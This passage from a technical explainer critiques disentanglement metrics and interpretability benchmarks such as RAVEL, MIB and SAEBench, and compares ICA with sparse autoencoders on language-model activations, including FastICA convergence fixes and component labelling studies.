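| Noise | Random numbers | No factors present |

They also varied the relationships between the factors. Some factors were independent, others were correlated, and in some tests one factor was an exact function of one or two others. Their example is an electric circuit in which temperature determines resistance, and resistance and current together determine voltage. Of these four measurable factors, only temperature and current can vary freely.

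A good score should have four properties:

1. Correlations between factors don't change the score of a fixed encoder.
2. The score is 1 if the encoder recovers every freely varying factor, and lower if it misses one.
3. Extra coordinates don't change the score if the factors are recovered equally well.
4. Coordinates unrelated to the factors score about zero.

No score has all four:

| Score | Correlated factors | Missing factors | Extra coordinates | Noise |
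|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCC (Pearson or Spearman) | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| R² | Passes | Partly | Fails | Passes |
| DCI disentanglement | Partly | Partly | Fails | Partly |
| MIG | Fails | Fails | Fails | Partly |
| T-MEX | Partly | Fails | Fails | Partly |

T-MEX, the last score in the table, comes from *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It tests whether each coordinate still depends on each factor once all the other factors are known, and counts the results that differ from the expected pattern, so a lower score is better.

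The constructed encoders let us identify exactly what went wrong, but they leave out discrete factors. This is a serious gap for language, where many plausible concepts are either present or absent.

### Correlated factors

Mixtures of correlated factors can look disentangled, which is easy to check by hand. Take three factors with variance one. The first is uncorrelated with the others and has its own coordinate. The other two have a correlation of ρ and are mixed:

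y₂ = s₂ + 0.5s₃

y₃ = s₃ + 0.5s₂

The covariance of y₂ with s₂ is 1 + 0.5ρ, and the variance of y₂ is 1.25 + ρ. Therefore

corr(s₂, y₂) = (1 + 0.5ρ) / √(1.25 + ρ)

By symmetry, s₃ has the same correlation with y₃. When ρ is 0, this correlation is 0.894, and the MCC is (1 + 0.894 + 0.894)/3 = 0.93. When ρ is 0.9, the correlation is 0.989 and the MCC is 0.99.

| Correlation between s₂ and s₃ | MCC | Correlation of y₂ with the wrong factor, s₃ |
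|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.91 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.93 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

MCC rises even though the mixing is the same in every row, because a mixture of two highly correlated factors closely resembles either one. In the team's experiments, the MCC of a linear mixture reached 0.97. In the first row, y₂ has no correlation with s₃ although it contains half of s₃.

Joshi and colleagues recommend R² for correlated factors. R² is 1 in every row, but only because this kind of mixing doesn't affect it. It therefore can't be used to check whether each learned component matches a single true factor, which is what MCC was meant to measure.

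DCI disentanglement was close to zero for any substantial mixing, so moderate and severe mixtures got nearly the same score. It also fell below 1 when the factors were perfectly separated but one was a function of another, because the probe could predict either factor from either coordinate.

A better test, used by Mueller and colleagues, is to choose the best coordinate for each concept on one data set, then measure its correlation with that concept on a second data set in which the concepts are uncorrelated. In the example, the MCC would then be 0.93 however correlated the concepts were in the first data set. This requires enough control over the data to balance the concepts, which T-MEX doesn't need. Since y₂ depends on s₃ even when s₂ is known, T-MEX should count two errors at any correlation short of ±1, though it would need more examples when the correlation is stronger.

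### Missing factors and extra coordinates

Joshi and colleagues' version of MCC averages only over matched pairs, so an encoder that kept one factor out of ten scored 1. R² fell roughly in line with the share of factors kept. When one factor was the cube of another, dropping it barely changed R², which is correct because no information was lost. But when a factor depended jointly on two others, dropping it lowered R² and D as if information had been lost. MCC stayed at 1 whichever factors were dropped, so none of the scores correctly reflected this kind of redundancy.

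The study includes a proof that DCI disentanglement (D) stays at 1 when an encoder drops independent factors, but in its experiment D declined steadily. The difference probably comes from how the importances are scaled. In the proof, a missing factor's importances can shrink to zero. If they must add up to one instead, even a factor that no coordinate predicts has importance spread over all of them, which lowers D.

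Extra coordinates caused errors in both directions. For the overcomplete mixture, D rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 times as many coordinates as factors to about 0.80 with ten times as many, even though the coordinates were still mixtures of all the factors.

A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose each coordinate is a random mixture of five independent factors. The coordinate that best matches a given factor typically has a correlation with it of about 0.69 among five coordinates, 0.90 among 50, and 0.97 among 500. With enough coordinates, one will happen to lie close to each factor, even though none was built to separate the factors. A probe can rely on those coordinates and ignore the rest. This effect is much weaker when each coordinate mixes hundreds of factors, as a random direction in a language model probably does.

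The distributed code had the opposite result. It takes both sine and cosine to determine an angle. As the team spread each factor over more coordinates, MCC fell from about 0.85 to 0.65, while D stayed near 1. R² fell sharply when the reshaped factors had extra coordinates. This is presumably why the study's table marks it as failing on this property, although the summary describes it as robust to them. Only adding duplicates left all the scores unchanged.

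### What pure noise scores

MCC gave pure noise a score of 0.83 when there were half as many coordinates as examples and as many coordinates as factors. In a small sample, unrelated variables have correlations that differ from zero by chance, and MCC picks out the largest ones. With m coordinates and n examples, the largest chance correlation for a factor is roughly

√(2 ln m / n)

Joshi and colleagues conclude that the ratio m/n determines the inflation, and they call MCC unreliable when it exceeds about 0.1. But their own formula depends on m only through its logarithm, so the same ratio can give very different results:

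| Coordinates | Examples | Ratio | Approximate score for noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 0.5 | 0.48 |
| 4,096 | 8,192 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 2,304 | 500 | 4.6 | 0.18 |
| 65,536 | 500 | 131 | 0.21 |
| 65,536 | 50,000 | 1.3 | 0.02 |

A score as high as 0.83 is possible only with a handful of examples, but even with 500 examples, an MCC of 0.2 may mean nothing. R² stayed near zero for noise because it was measured on examples the probe had not seen. D rose moderately when there were few examples.

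### Comparing a small ICA basis with a large SAE

ICA on Gemma 2 2B gives at most 2,304 components, while an SAE on the same layer may have 65,536 latents. With 500 examples, chance correlations alone give the SAE only a small advantage on MCC (0.21, against 0.18 for ICA), but that estimate assumes that no coordinate is extremely sparse. Suppose a concept is present in five of 500 texts and a latent is active on only one text. If that text is one of the five, the correlation is 0.45. A dictionary with thousands of such latents will contain many accidental matches.

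The size of the dictionary also affects the other scores. If a factor is split equally between two coordinates, its completeness is 0.91 with 2,304 coordinates and 0.94 with 65,536, because the logarithm's base is the number of coordinates. Informativeness and explicitness tend to rise with size as well.

But MCC can also underrate the SAE. Suppose half of all texts have a concept, and the SAE splits it between two latents that are each active on half of those texts. Each latent has a correlation of only 0.58 with the concept, even though neither responds to anything else and DCI disentanglement would be 1. A higher MCC for ICA might therefore mean that its components are purer, or only that the SAE has divided the concept more finely.

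Joshi and colleagues recommend computing every score on a null encoder too, using the same numbers of coordinates, factors and examples. A null encoder outputs random or constant coordinates. For an SAE, Gaussian noise would be too easy to beat because it isn't sparse. Shuffling each latent's activations across the examples keeps its sparsity but removes any real connection to the factors.

They also recommend comparisons at matched dimensions. One could train an SAE with 2,304 latents, but hedging, where one latent partly represents several correlated factors, may be worse in an SAE that small. One could instead select 2,304 latents from the large SAE, provided the selection doesn't use the labels. *CausalVerse* (2025), a benchmark of simulated scenes, uses a version of MCC that keeps only the coordinates that best match the true factors. This equalizes the numbers of factors and coordinates,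 but it doesn't remove the larger dictionary's advantage, because it still chooses from all the coordinates.

Every score becomes more reliable with more examples. In the tests with five factors, MCC usually stabilized by 100 examples, while D took about 500. A probe on 65,536 latents needs far more examples, or a strong penalty on its weights. A larger dictionary produces more high correlations by chance, but choosing each match on one half of the data and measuring its correlation on the other half removes most of this advantage.

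Using several scores together helps to identify what is wrong with a decomposition. High R² with low D and low MCC suggests that the factors are present but mixed. High D with low completeness suggests that the decomposition has split single factors across several components. If R² on unseen examples is low, the factors may be missing or stored nonlinearly, and a more flexible probe can help to tell which.

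## How do benchmarks test disentanglement in language models?

MCC, DCI and MIG all require the true factors, and nobody can list those for a language model. Benchmarks for language models therefore use concepts that people can label, such as a city's country or the profession in a biography. They test whether a few coordinates encode the concept, and whether changing those coordinates changes that concept and nothing else. MCC and DCI only measure how coordinates and factors vary together, so they have no equivalent of the second test.

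The choice of concepts limits these benchmarks. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* that human concepts may not match the variables a model uses.

### Changing a city's country but not its language

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, built a benchmark from facts about cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Each city has six attributes: country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude. To test a decomposition on "country", a researcher first chooses the coordinates that seem to hold a city's country, then tries to move Paris to Japan:

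1. Run the model on "Paris is in the country of" and take the activation at the last token of "Paris" in one layer.
2. Run the model on "Tokyo is a large city" and take the activation at the last token of "Tokyo" in the same layer.
3. Decompose both activations, and replace Paris's scores on the country coordinates with Tokyo's.
4. Convert the result back into an activation, put it into the model's run on the Paris prompt, and let the model finish. It should now answer "Japan" instead of "France".
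5. Make the same replacement while the model processes "People in Paris speak". It should still answer "French".

This operation is called an interchange intervention. Its advantage over setting a coordinate to an arbitrary number is that every score comes from a real input.

The two-neuron layer shows why the choice of coordinates matters. A negative sentence in the past tense has the activation (−1.4, 0.2), and a positive sentence in the present tense has (1.4, −0.2). Copying the sentiment score from the second sentence to the first gives (0.2, 1.4), which is the activation of a positive sentence in the past tense. Copying the value of neuron 1 instead gives (1.4, 0.2), which changes the sentiment score from −1 to 1.24 but also changes the tense score from 1 to −0.68.

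RAVEL has two scores for each attribute. Cause is the share of prompts about that attribute for which the answer changes to the other entity's value. Isolation is the share of prompts about the remaining attributes for which the answer stays the same, averaged over those attributes. The final score is their average:

Disentangle = (Cause + Isolation)/2

Either score is easy to maximise on its own. Replacing the whole activation should give a high Cause score, and changing nothing gives a high Isolation score.

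### The first RAVEL results

Huang and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B, a language model from 2023, on entities and prompts for which it usually gave correct answers. They compared several ways of finding the coordinates. PCA and the SAE, which had 16,384 latents, found their directions without labels. They then trained a linear classifier with a sparsity penalty to predict each attribute, and used the coordinates with large weights.

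The other methods used labels to find the directions or neurons themselves. The strongest was distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a set of perpendicular directions by training on interchange interventions. Ordinary DAS trains only for Cause, while its multi-task version also trains for Isolation. The table shows Disentangle scores out of 100, both for entities absent from the training data and for new prompts about entities in it.

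| Method | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the whole activation | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| PCA | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| SAE | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Linear probe trained to erase the attribute | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Neurons chosen by a learned mask | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

An intervention that changed nothing would average about 48. It would score about 95 on Isolation, because Llama 2 answered about 95% of the selected prompts correctly, and close to 0 on Cause. The SAE did about as well, and PCA did worse. PCA's score is close to that of replacing everything, probably because its best results usually came from swapping the largest number of components the team tried.

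The average also hides very different failures. These are the scores for two attributes of new cities:

| Method | Country: Cause | Country: Isolation | Language: Cause | Language: Isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 58.6 | 36.3 | 33.3 | 34.2 |
| SAE | 70.0 | 40.4 | 5.0 | 91.8 |
| Multi-task DAS | 65.6 | 82.7 | 51.7 | 86.4 |

The SAE's country latents usually changed the answer about the country, but they also changed most other answers. Its language latents left other attributes unchanged only because they had almost no effect on anything.

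Country and language are one of the hardest pairs to separate. All five supervised methods struggled with them, although they separated language from continent. This is possibly because the model partly computes a city's language from its country in later layers. If so, changing the country would also change the language, even if the earlier layer stored the two separately. A score of 100 may therefore be impossible, and a low score can result from how the model computes language as well as from a poor decomposition.

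RAVEL measures whether a set of coordinates controls one attribute without affecting others, but the set can be large. A decomposition that spreads "country" over 200 coordinates can get a perfect score if none of them affects another attribute. RAVEL therefore doesn't test for a one-to-one match between coordinates and concepts.

### Later RAVEL results

The 2024 scores come from an old model and an SAE trained on a narrow set of sentences. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a wider benchmark of interpretability methods, repeated the test on newer models with public SAEs, using only the country, continent and language of cities. It also replaced the linear classifier with a mask trained on interventions to select coordinates. The table gives the percentage of interventions on Gemma 2 2B that had the intended result, at the best layer for each method. The model's output should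 change for half of the prompts and stay the same for the other half, so changing nothing would score about 50.

| Method | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing the whole activation | 62 | 57 | 56 |
| PCA with a mask | 70 | 53 | 56 |
| SAE with a mask | 72 | 56 | 59 |
| Neurons with a mask | 71 | 65 | 58 |
| DAS | 85 | 67 | 70 |

The SAE scored slightly higher than PCA on every attribute, but for "country" it did no better than replacing the whole activation. On Llama 3.1 8B, the SAE again scored close to PCA, and masked neurons outperformed both on all three attributes.

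SAEs can score higher in other versions of the test. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) measured a Disentangle score of 0.71 and a Cause score of 0.68 for a public SAE with about 65,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B, which implies an Isolation score of about 0.74. In the *MIB* version, SAEs from the same public collection averaged 62% over the three attributes. The two versions differ in their prompts, attributes and mask training, so their scores aren't comparable.

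Among newer SAE designs, *AdaptiveK* (2025) reports 0.60 for Cause and 0.65 for Isolation. Its Cause score is roughly double that of other SAEs of similar sparsity. *C²R* (2026) adds a training penalty that reduces absorption, but its RAVEL scores are about the same as without the penalty. So reducing absorption, a known fault of SAEs, doesn't necessarily make attributes easier to change separately.

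### The design of SAEBench

RAVEL covers only facts about entities. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) combined it with seven other measurements and applied the suite to more than 200 SAEs. They trained seven types of SAE on the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and the smaller Pythia-160M, with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents. The seven added measurements are sparse probing, targeted probe perturbation (TPP), spurious correlation removal (SCR), automated interpretation, and tests of reconstruction, feature absorption and the removal of dangerous biology knowledge.

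SAEs that reconstructed activations best for a given sparsity often did not do best on the other tests. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn general and specific latents together in nested groups, reconstructed activations slightly less well than several other types. But they did best on RAVEL, TPP, SCR and absorption at the usual sparsity of 40 to 200 active latents per token. Karvonen and colleagues advise against combining the tests into one score, because the tests use different scales and any weighting would be arbitrary.

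### Sparse probing

Sparse probing measures how well a few latents predict a concept. Suppose the concept is positive sentiment in product reviews. The benchmark averages each latent's activation over the tokens of a review, then finds the k latents whose averages differ most between positive and negative reviews. It trains a logistic regression, a linear classifier, on those latents alone and measures its accuracy on new reviews. The original version has 35 tasks, covering professions, product types, sentiment, news topics, and human and programming languages. A later version uses 113 data sets.

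With k = 1, a high score means that a single latent carries most of the information about the concept. This resembles completeness in DCI, but a high score doesn't show that the latent is free of other concepts. In the two-neuron layer, the sign of neuron 1 perfectly separates positive from negative sentences, and the sign of neuron 2 perfectly separates past from present tense. Sparse probing with one neuron would therefore score 100% on both concepts, although each neuron mixes the two. The test also doesn't intervene on the latent, so it can't show whether the model uses it.

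A low score is also ambiguous. If an SAE has separate latents for positive reviews of books and positive reviews of electronics, neither latent will predict positive sentiment well by itself. Comparing the scores at k = 1 and k = 5 helps detect such splitting.

### Removing a concept from a probe

TPP and SCR both remove latents and measure the effect on linear probes. Karvonen and colleagues introduced TPP and the automated form of SCR in their 2024 paper. To choose which latents to remove, they compute an attribution score for latent a and concept c:

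I(a, c) = (d_a · p_c)(ā_with − ā_without)

Here d_a is the latent's decoder direction and p_c holds the weights of a probe for the concept. The dot product is the effect of one unit of the latent on the probe. The second bracket is the latent's average activation on texts with the concept minus its average activation on texts without it. A latent scores high if it pushes the probe towards the concept and is more active when the concept is present, or if it pushes the probe away from the concept and is less active when the concept is present.

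TPP uses several classes of the same kind, such as accountant, architect, attorney, dentist and filmmaker. After training a probe for each profession, the researcher sets the N latents with the highest attribution for "dentist" to zero and measures how much accuracy each probe loses. The same procedure follows for the other professions. If A_j is the accuracy of probe j and A_{i,j} is its accuracy after the removal of the latents for class i, the score is

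TPP = mean over i = j of (A_j − A_{i,j}) − mean over i ≠ j of (A_j − A_{i,j})

For example, if each removal costs the intended probe 25 percentage points and the other probes 2 points on average, the score is 0.23. (The papers print the differences with the opposite sign, but treat higher scores as better.)

SCR starts from a classifier that has learned the wrong thing. The researcher trains it to distinguish professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it relies partly on gender. The next step is to set to zero the N latents with the strongest attribution, positive or negative, for a separate gender probe. If gender and profession have separate latents, the classifier should now do better on a balanced set that includes female professors and male nurses. The score is

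SCR = (A_after − A_before)/(A_best − A_before)

where A_best is the accuracy of a probe trained directly on profession. If accuracy rises from 65% to 80% and the best possible value is 95%, the score is 0.5. If the gender latents also carry information about profession, removing them hurts the classifier and lowers the score.

Setting latents to zero is a stricter test than steering. Pushing one strong latent may change a model's behaviour even if the concept is spread over many latents, but removing the concept completely requires finding all of them. TPP and SCR therefore measure whether a small group of latents contains a concept, and whether that group is separate from the groups for other concepts. Karvonen and colleagues focus on N = 20, since a person could inspect that many latents.

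TPP and SCR both measure effects on probes rather than on the model's output, so neither shows that the model uses the concept. TPP also covers only classes within one category, so it would not detect that the "dentist" latents also carry gender unless this affected another profession's probe. SCR covers pairs of different concepts, such as profession and gender, but only one pair at a time. Chanin found both scores unreliable and advised against using them.

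### Automated interpretation and the SAEBench version of RAVEL

Automated interpretation uses a language model, GPT-4o mini, in two steps. The model first receives passages with the tokens that activate a latent marked, and writes a description of the latent, such as "Arabic text". It then receives the description and 14 unmarked passages, and predicts which passages activate the latent. Ten of the passages are random, two contain the latent's highest activations, and two are sampled with a preference for strong activations. The score is the average accuracy of these predictions over 1,000 latents.

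If the random passages don't activate the latent, predicting that no passage does is right for 10 of the 14 passages and scores 0.71, so scores between 0.8 and 0.9 are less impressive than they look.

The test measures whether a short description fits a latent, which is only loosely related to disentanglement. Ten copies of the same latent would all score well, and so would a latent for all animals except dogs, if the description mentioned the exception. A latent that mixes two concepts can also score well if the description names both.

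For RAVEL, SAEBench uses three attributes of cities and three of Nobel laureates. It selects latents by training a mask on 7,000 interventions to increase both Cause and Isolation, then tests them on another 3,000. Learning a rotation of the activations together with the mask gives a score of 0.87, which serves as an upper reference point. Because the mask is trained on labelled interventions, a high score shows that a suitable set of latents exists, but not that a researcher could find it by reading descriptions of the latents.

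Chanin's scores for the 65,000-latent SAE show how much the scales differ:

| Test | SAE score | Reference point |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.72 | About 0.65 for raw neurons |
| Automated interpretation | 0.84 | About 0.71 for always predicting "not active" |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.09 | 0 for no effect |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.17 | 0 for no effect |
| RAVEL | 0.71 | About 0.5 for changing nothing |

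Random directions can be a harder baseline to beat. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found that partly random SAEs did nearly as well as trained ones on several tests.

### The PCA baseline

SAEBench charts PCA as a comparison for the SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues fitted it to 200 million activations and treated every principal component as a latent. They used the PCA matrix as the encoder, its transpose as the decoder, and the average activation as the offset. With all its components, PCA reconstructs every activation perfectly, but nearly all components are non-zero on every token. On Gemma 2 2B, about 2,304 components are active per token, compared with 20 to 1,000 latents for the SAEs.

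The paper plots PCA's scores but does not give the exact values. According to its text, SAEs were significantly more interpretable than PCA components under automated interpretation. SAEs also outperformed PCA on sparse probing, by a substantially larger margin at k = 5 than at k = 1.

Some of the tests suit SAEs better than PCA. Automated interpretation depends on whether a latent is active, which is a natural distinction for SAE latents but not for PCA components, which are almost never zero. Setting a score to zero also switches an SAE latent off but sets a PCA component to its average value. If a component were +1 for male biographies and −1 for female ones, setting it to zero would still remove the difference. If a concept is rare, its average is close to its value when absent, so the two operations are similar.

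SAEBench also compares SAEs with raw neurons on some tests, but it does not include ICA. PCA has far fewer directions than an SAE, its scores aren't sparse, and it chooses directions by variance alone. ICA differs from PCA mainly in how it chooses directions, so without ICA the benchmark can't show whether the SAEs' lead over PCA comes from sparsity and extra latents or just from a better choice of directions.

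### A supervised dictionary as the reference point

A low score on any of these tests could mean that the decomposition is bad or that the task is too hard for any decomposition. To distinguish the two, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, used labels to build a good set of directions and compared SAEs with it. They chose a task that researchers had already studied in detail in GPT-2 Small. The model has to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary".

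Three attributes describe each sentence: the name that is the answer, the repeated name, and which of them comes first. For every value of every attribute, the team computed one direction, such as

u(answer = Mary) = average activation when the answer is Mary − average activation over all sentences

They rebuilt each activation as the overall average plus three of these directions, one per attribute. The same formula recovers the sentiment direction in the two-neuron layer, where the average activation of the two kinds of positive sentence is (0.8, 0.6) and the overall average is zero. But if three quarters of positive sentences were in the past tense and three quarters of negative ones in the present, the formula would give (0.5, 1.0), which mixes sentiment with tense. The method therefore suits sentences built from templates, in which researchers can vary each attribute separately.

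Makelov and colleagues then ran three tests on the supervised directions and on SAEs:

1. Replace the activations in the relevant parts of the model with their reconstructions, and check how much of the model's preference for the right name remains. Then remove the reconstructions and check whether the preference disappears.
2. Change one attribute, for example by subtracting the direction for "Mary" and adding the one for another name. Check whether the model's next token matches the one it gives when the activation comes from a sentence that really contains the new name.
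3. Measure how closely the inputs that activate each latent match a value of an attribute, or a simple combination of values.

An SAE might represent "Mary" with different latents from the supervised ones and still be useful, so the team allowed each edit to remove and add any of the SAE's active latents, up to two in total. This creates a loophole, since an SAE could have one latent for each complete combination of names and order. Swapping that latent would change the answer correctly but also overwrite everything else. To detect this, the team measured how much of the reconstruction each edit removed.

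The simplest SAEs, trained on sentences from the task, reconstructed the activations well but were much worse than the supervised directions at changing attributes. Newer types, especially those that keep only the k largest latent activations, were competitive. But these SAEs had also trained on the task's sentences, and the best ones had only three active latents, the same as the number of attributes. Simple SAEs trained on general web text did worse at both reconstruction and editing, so the good results may not hold for public SAEs, which usually train on general text.

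This approach covers more aspects of disentanglement than any single test in SAEBench, because it checks reconstruction, separate control and interpretability on the same task. Its scope is narrow, though, because someone has to work out the right attributes for each task beforehand, and it doesn't evaluate the many latents unrelated to the task. Makelov and colleagues found that the choice of attributes strongly affected how well the supervised directions worked.

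## How does ICA compare with sparse autoencoders on language models?

SAEBench leaves ICA out, but two studies have compared it with SAEs on language models. The first, from 2023, found SAE latents easier to interpret, and SAEs later became the standard tool. The second, from June 2026, found ICA about as good as SAEs on one benchmark test and often better on another. The two studies used different tests, models and versions of ICA, so the second result doesn't necessarily overturn the first.

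### The 2023 comparison

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained SAEs on Pythia-70M, a small language model with six layers and 512-dimensional activations. They compared SAE latents with ICA components, PCA components, neurons and random directions, using 150 of each per layer. Their measure was an early form of automated interpretation:

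1. Take 50,000 text fragments of 64 tokens each, and find the 20 that activate the direction most.
2. Show five of these to the language model GPT-4, with the activation on each token scaled from 0 to 10, and ask it for a description.
3. Give the description to an older model, GPT-3.5, which predicts the activation on each token of ten more fragments. Five of these activate the direction strongly and five are random.
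4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

A perfect description would score 1, but typical scores are far lower. The first five latents of one SAE scored between −0.11 and 0.57, and the highest-scoring one responds mainly to the number 5.

SAE latents scored far higher than the alternatives in the early layers, but their lead shrank in deeper layers. In the second-to-last layer ICA did about as well, and in the last layer the SAE had almost no advantage. ICA was the best of the alternatives, while neurons did no better than random directions. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that either SAEs or the test itself may work less well in later layers. Directions in late layers are often easiest to explain by their effect on the model's output, which GPT-4 wasn't given.

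The team also checked whether the test was fair to ICA, since an SAE latent activates only above a learned threshold, whereas an ICA component is almost never exactly zero. Keeping only the largest ICA scores for each activation, as many as the SAE had active latents, narrowed the interpretability gap only slightly. SAEs with fewer latents than the activation has dimensions were about as interpretable as larger ones, so the SAE's lead did not come from being overcomplete, as is usually argued.

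The team acknowledged a weakness in their ICA baseline. ICA converged slowly, so they fitted it to only about 4 million activations, while the SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million. Liu and Han add that the baseline used a standard CPU implementation, and that such implementations often fail to converge on language-model activations. Poor convergence seems a more serious problem than the small sample, because Liu and Han later got usable components from only one million activations. In the 2023 study, the team also tested editing the model's behaviour, which took fewer changes with SAE latents than with PCA components, but they did not include ICA in that test.

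In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues reported one result that favours ICA's approach. Latents with higher kurtosis tended to have better interpretability scores, which they note fits the central-limit argument behind ICA. The correlation was weak, given as 0.24 in the text and 0.15 in a table.

### Making FastICA converge

FastICA runs into two problems on language-model activations. First, a few tokens have extremely long activations. If one token in a thousand has an activation 100 times as long as the others, it contributes about 91% of the total squared length, so it largely determines the whitening step. Second, GPT-2 Small can have 768 components per layer, and a single one that keeps oscillating is enough to make the whole layer fail the usual stopping rule.

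Liu and Han made three changes:

1. They divide each activation by its length before centring and whitening.
2. If some components are still moving when the iterations run out, they accept the layer as long as 95% of the components have settled. They keep the rest but mark them as unstable.
3. If the layer still fails, they fit it again with half as many components, and keep halving until it passes or would fall below 16 components.

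The table shows how many of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers passed with the first two changes.

| Activations used | Raw, usual rule | Normalized, usual rule | Raw, 95% rule | Normalized, 95% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| 3,000 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 100,000 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 10 |

With a million activations, the two changes also reduce total iterations by 21.5%. Normalization accounts for six of the eight extra layers, and the other two come from a looser definition of success.

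The first row shows why convergence should not be treated as a sign of quality. With only 1,000 activations in 768 dimensions, a direction that points at one activation has an excess kurtosis of about 590. FastICA can converge quickly on such directions, even though they describe single tokens rather than factors. This effect is negligible in the main GPT-2 results, which use a million activations.

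The third change matters most for Gemma 2 2B. A full fit would give each layer 2,304 components, but the highest-numbered component in Liu and Han's random sample from its layers is 890. Most of those layers therefore probably kept 1,152 components or fewer. A later release, *ICA Lens for google/gemma-2-2b*, has all 2,304 components for each of the 26 layers, and each layer's fit ran for exactly 50 iterations. The identical iteration counts suggest that the fits stopped at a fixed limit rather than when they passed a convergence test, so the published results may not apply to these components.

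### What the components respond to

To see whether people could interpret the components, Liu and Han drew 50 at random from each of three models. Annotators viewed each component's strongest examples in an interactive tool, proposed a label, then wrote sentences that should activate the component and similar ones that should not.

| Model | High confidence | Medium | Low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
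| GPT-2 Small | 44 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 43 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B Base | 40 | 1 | 4 | 5 |

Of the 150 components, 142 received a label, 127 of them with high confidence. One GPT-2 component responds to the word "after". Its score was −22.7 (the minus sign is arbitrary) in "The puppy ran after the ball" and +1.5 when "through" replaced "after". Another responds to talk about video games. It scored 21.5 on advice about when to fight a dragon, but 0.2 on a sentence with the same structure about when to leave a dinner.

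About two thirds of the components track a word, a short phrase or a surface form such as an initial letter. Others respond to broader patterns, including immigration policy, clinical study protocols and references to one of two alternatives mentioned earlier.

Liu and Han measured this range as the amount of preceding text that a component needs, which they call its effective receptive field. For each component, they collected the examples, usually about 20, on which its score has the same sign as its strongest score and is at least half as large. They ran the model on only the target token of each example, then on the last two tokens, and so on up to 11. An example's receptive field is the length of the shortest passage that puts the component back among the 15 strongest at the target token, with the right sign. The component's receptive field is the average over its examples.

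Early layers have mostly local components and later layers have more that depend on context, but every layer has both. The components that need the most context are often most common in the middle layers. Components with higher kurtosis tend to need less context, with correlations of −0.41 to −0.50 across the three models. This may help explain why interpretability scores rise with kurtosis, since a pattern that fits in one or two tokens is easy to spot in a list of examples. It also means that the high labelling rate is stronger evidence about words and phrases than about abstract factors, such as a writer's intention.

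The components can also show how context changes the representation of an ambiguous word. Liu and Han wrote a paragraph that uses "bank" four times, twice for a financial institution and twice for the edge of a river. In GPT-2's input embeddings, all four have identical scores, because the embedding depends only on the token. In later layers, the first financial use scores high on components for finance and investment, while the first river use scores high on components for water, places and sitting. The last river use still scores high on financial components, because the clarifying words "of earth" come after it and can't affect its representation. No single component separates the two meanings. They differ in a mixture of several components, which is useful for interpreting the model's state but doesn't give one coordinate per factor.

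### How far can the labels be trusted?

The study had no control group for its labels. Liu and Han used random directions to compare kurtosis, but nobody annotated those directions or labeled SAE latents by the same procedure. The study therefore can't show that ICA components are easier to label than random directions or SAE latents. The 2023 study used a cruder measure of interpretability but applied it to every method.

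ICA has to return a complete set of components, so the sample includes some that are close to Gaussian, and these are a rough substitute for random directions. Six of the eight unclear components had an excess kurtosis below 1.5, while almost all the high-confidence ones were well above it. This suggests that annotators did not find a pattern in everything they saw. But the annotation tool displayed each component's kurtosis, so they knew which components were supposed to be unusual.

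Liu and Han describe the annotators as experts but don't say how many there were or how often two of them would independently choose the same label. Their main safeguard was a second audit, in which another expert tested the 127 high-confidence labels by writing new sentences that should or should not activate each component, then scored each label from 0 to 10. The auditor found 121 labels supported and 6 partly supported, and gave 112 a score of at least 8. Many labels also became more precise. For instance, "Scientific research, Citation" became a label for the full stop at the end of a title in a reference list.

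The contrasting sentences strengthen the audit because they can expose a wrong label. But the auditor knew the original label, which makes agreement more likely, and the audit excluded labels that were already in doubt.

The annotators also labelled only the side of each ICA component with the strongest example, although the two sides may respond to different things. The figure of 142 out of 150 therefore describes single sides rather than whole components. This matters for disentanglement because a component can receive a high-confidence label even if it mixes two factors, for example if one side tracks video games and the other tracks legal citations.

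### Sparse probing

Liu and Han next ran SAEBench's sparse probing test, which measures how well a few coordinates predict a concept. They used eight data sets and two layers from each model. They compared ICA with public SAEs, PCA and ITDA, an alternative to SAEs that also takes little compute.

In *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025) build a dictionary from activations instead of training an encoder and decoder. They decompose each new activation with matching pursuit, which picks the dictionary entry that best matches the activation, subtracts its contribution, and repeats on what is left. The result is sparse, like an SAE's. Replacing activations in Pythia models with their ITDA reconstructions harmed predictions about as much as SAE reconstructions did, or slightly more. Every dictionary entry comes from a known token in a known text,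 so researchers can compare two models' dictionaries by checking which tokens they share.

In Liu and Han's test, ICA was competitive with the public SAEs and consistently better than PCA and ITDA. The comparison with PCA is the most informative because both methods can start from the same activations and have the same number of components. ICA's lead therefore suggests that non-Gaussianity is a better guide to useful directions than variance.

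To run the benchmark, the team split every ICA and PCA component into two coordinates:

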